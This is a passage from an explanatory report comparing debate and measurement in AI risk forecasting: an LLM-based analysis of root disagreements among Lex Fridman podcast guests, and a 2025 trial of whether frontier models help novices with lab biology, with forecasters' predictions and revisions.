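Rosenberg and colleagues saw a difference in outlook behind these numbers. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the second group has to rely on theory, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs an argument for it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that people who make them should worry if they can't persuade those with a good forecasting record. That reply is weakened by the fact that the same kind of forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

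### What podcast guests disagree about

A debate could fail to produce agreement because the two sides want different things, in which case no evidence would help. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for signs of this in interviews released on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026.

Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI and broke the argument for each into five types of premises: definitions, claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about what causes what, and values. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and decided the result. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for contradictions between their arguments. If resolving one contradiction would also remove another, only the first counted as a "root".

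| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a bad one.

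Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small to be sure. In arguments about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts.

The method has several weaknesses. One interviewer chose the guests, and the show leans towards science and technology. Most of the people whose arguments Koçak and colleagues compare never debated each other, and they might have cleared up some of the contradictions in conversation. The 193 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on existential risk make more than 9,000 pairs, so one argument can appear in about a hundred of them. Koçak and colleagues widen their margins of error to allow for this.

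A more serious problem is that speakers often leave their values unstated. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to supply. Of the premises about values, 42.5% were unstated. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers, but they couldn't check unstated premises against a recording. Koçak and colleagues reply that the adversarial collaboration, which gave participants months to reveal their values, also found mainly differences over causes and forecasts.

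Agreeing that extinction is terrible doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking, and the national security professionals surveyed in 2026 disagreed about that. Values may therefore affect what people want done about AI more than they affect how dangerous people think it is.

### A forecast with a known result

An experiment can test whether language models help untrained people do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants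 had 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged their work didn't know which group it came from.

Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks (6.6%), and so did four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). Before the results came out, Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, had arranged for 77 forecasters to predict them. Parry and colleagues report the medians:

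| Group | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the superforecasters and the virologists. These groups are small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. But when they resampled the data, the order stayed the same more than three-quarters of the time.

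The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated beginners. They expected nearly a third to succeed without AI, perhaps because the work has become easy for them. They also expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI. Their medians imply that it would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

The trial is also better evidence about how hard the tasks are than about how much AI helps. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. With so few successes in either group, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The forecasters' medians imply a 2.25-fold increase, within that range. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling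 of the odds.

Other results from the trial favour AI slightly. The AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and on one task it succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend.

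These results give some support to both sides of the argument about hands-on skill. More than half of the internet-only group completed one task that experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, but hardly anyone completed the full set of tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that written answers couldn't.

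### How much the forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

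That change is modest after such a large error, but it is reasonable because the outbreak question also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, which a trial with novices can't measure. The question is also about 2028, when attackers will have much better models than those of mid-2025.

The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found higher success rates. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a quarter of the AI group and only 5% of the others succeeded, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A tenfold increase in novices' success, from 5% to 50%, would raise the estimated risk about fourfold.

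The forecasters didn't expect such results soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. For 2026, the middle half of forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one successful person in a group of that size. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI improves on written tests, so this close agreement is not very reassuring.

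Parry and colleagues also found a notably narrower interquartile range for estimates of the outbreak risk in the second survey. They suggest that the trial's results and the other forecasters' answers both contributed, since participants had seen both by then. Delphi studies encourage people to move towards the middle of the group, and people often do so even without new facts. To separate the effect of the results from that of the answers, the organisers would have had to show some forecasters only the results and others only their colleagues' answers. Twelve people had also dropped out, which may have affected the range.

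No repeat of the trial with newer models appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the best evidence on novices in a real laboratory comes from AI that is well over a year old. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models during it. The same author warns that trials may underestimate AI because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Many specialists consider AI that helps teams of experts the greater danger, but testing for this would be considerably harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

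### Argument compared with measurement

Neither the debate nor the trial changed the typical estimate much. In the debate, the concerned group's median fell by a fifth and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. The trial lowered the median outbreak forecast by a third. The comparison is rough because the trial's forecasters answered a narrower question about a nearer date and weren't chosen for disagreeing with each other.

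The groups differed more clearly in the direction of their changes. About three-quarters of the 35 forecasters who revised their estimates after the trial lowered them. The sceptics who spent 80 hours on the arguments split almost evenly between raising and lowering their estimates. Half of the concerned participants who changed their minds during the debate did so because of what governments and the public were doing, which they could have learned from the news without taking part.

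The trial also settled a years-long dispute among specialists about how well beginners do in a laboratory without AI. According to the METR post, that baseline will make it easier to interpret a larger effect if a later trial finds one. The debate settled no comparable question, but it showed which disagreement to investigate. Sceptics and worried people agreed almost exactly on whether very capable AI was coming this century, but their estimates of how likely it was to deliberately wipe people out differed by a factor of 600.
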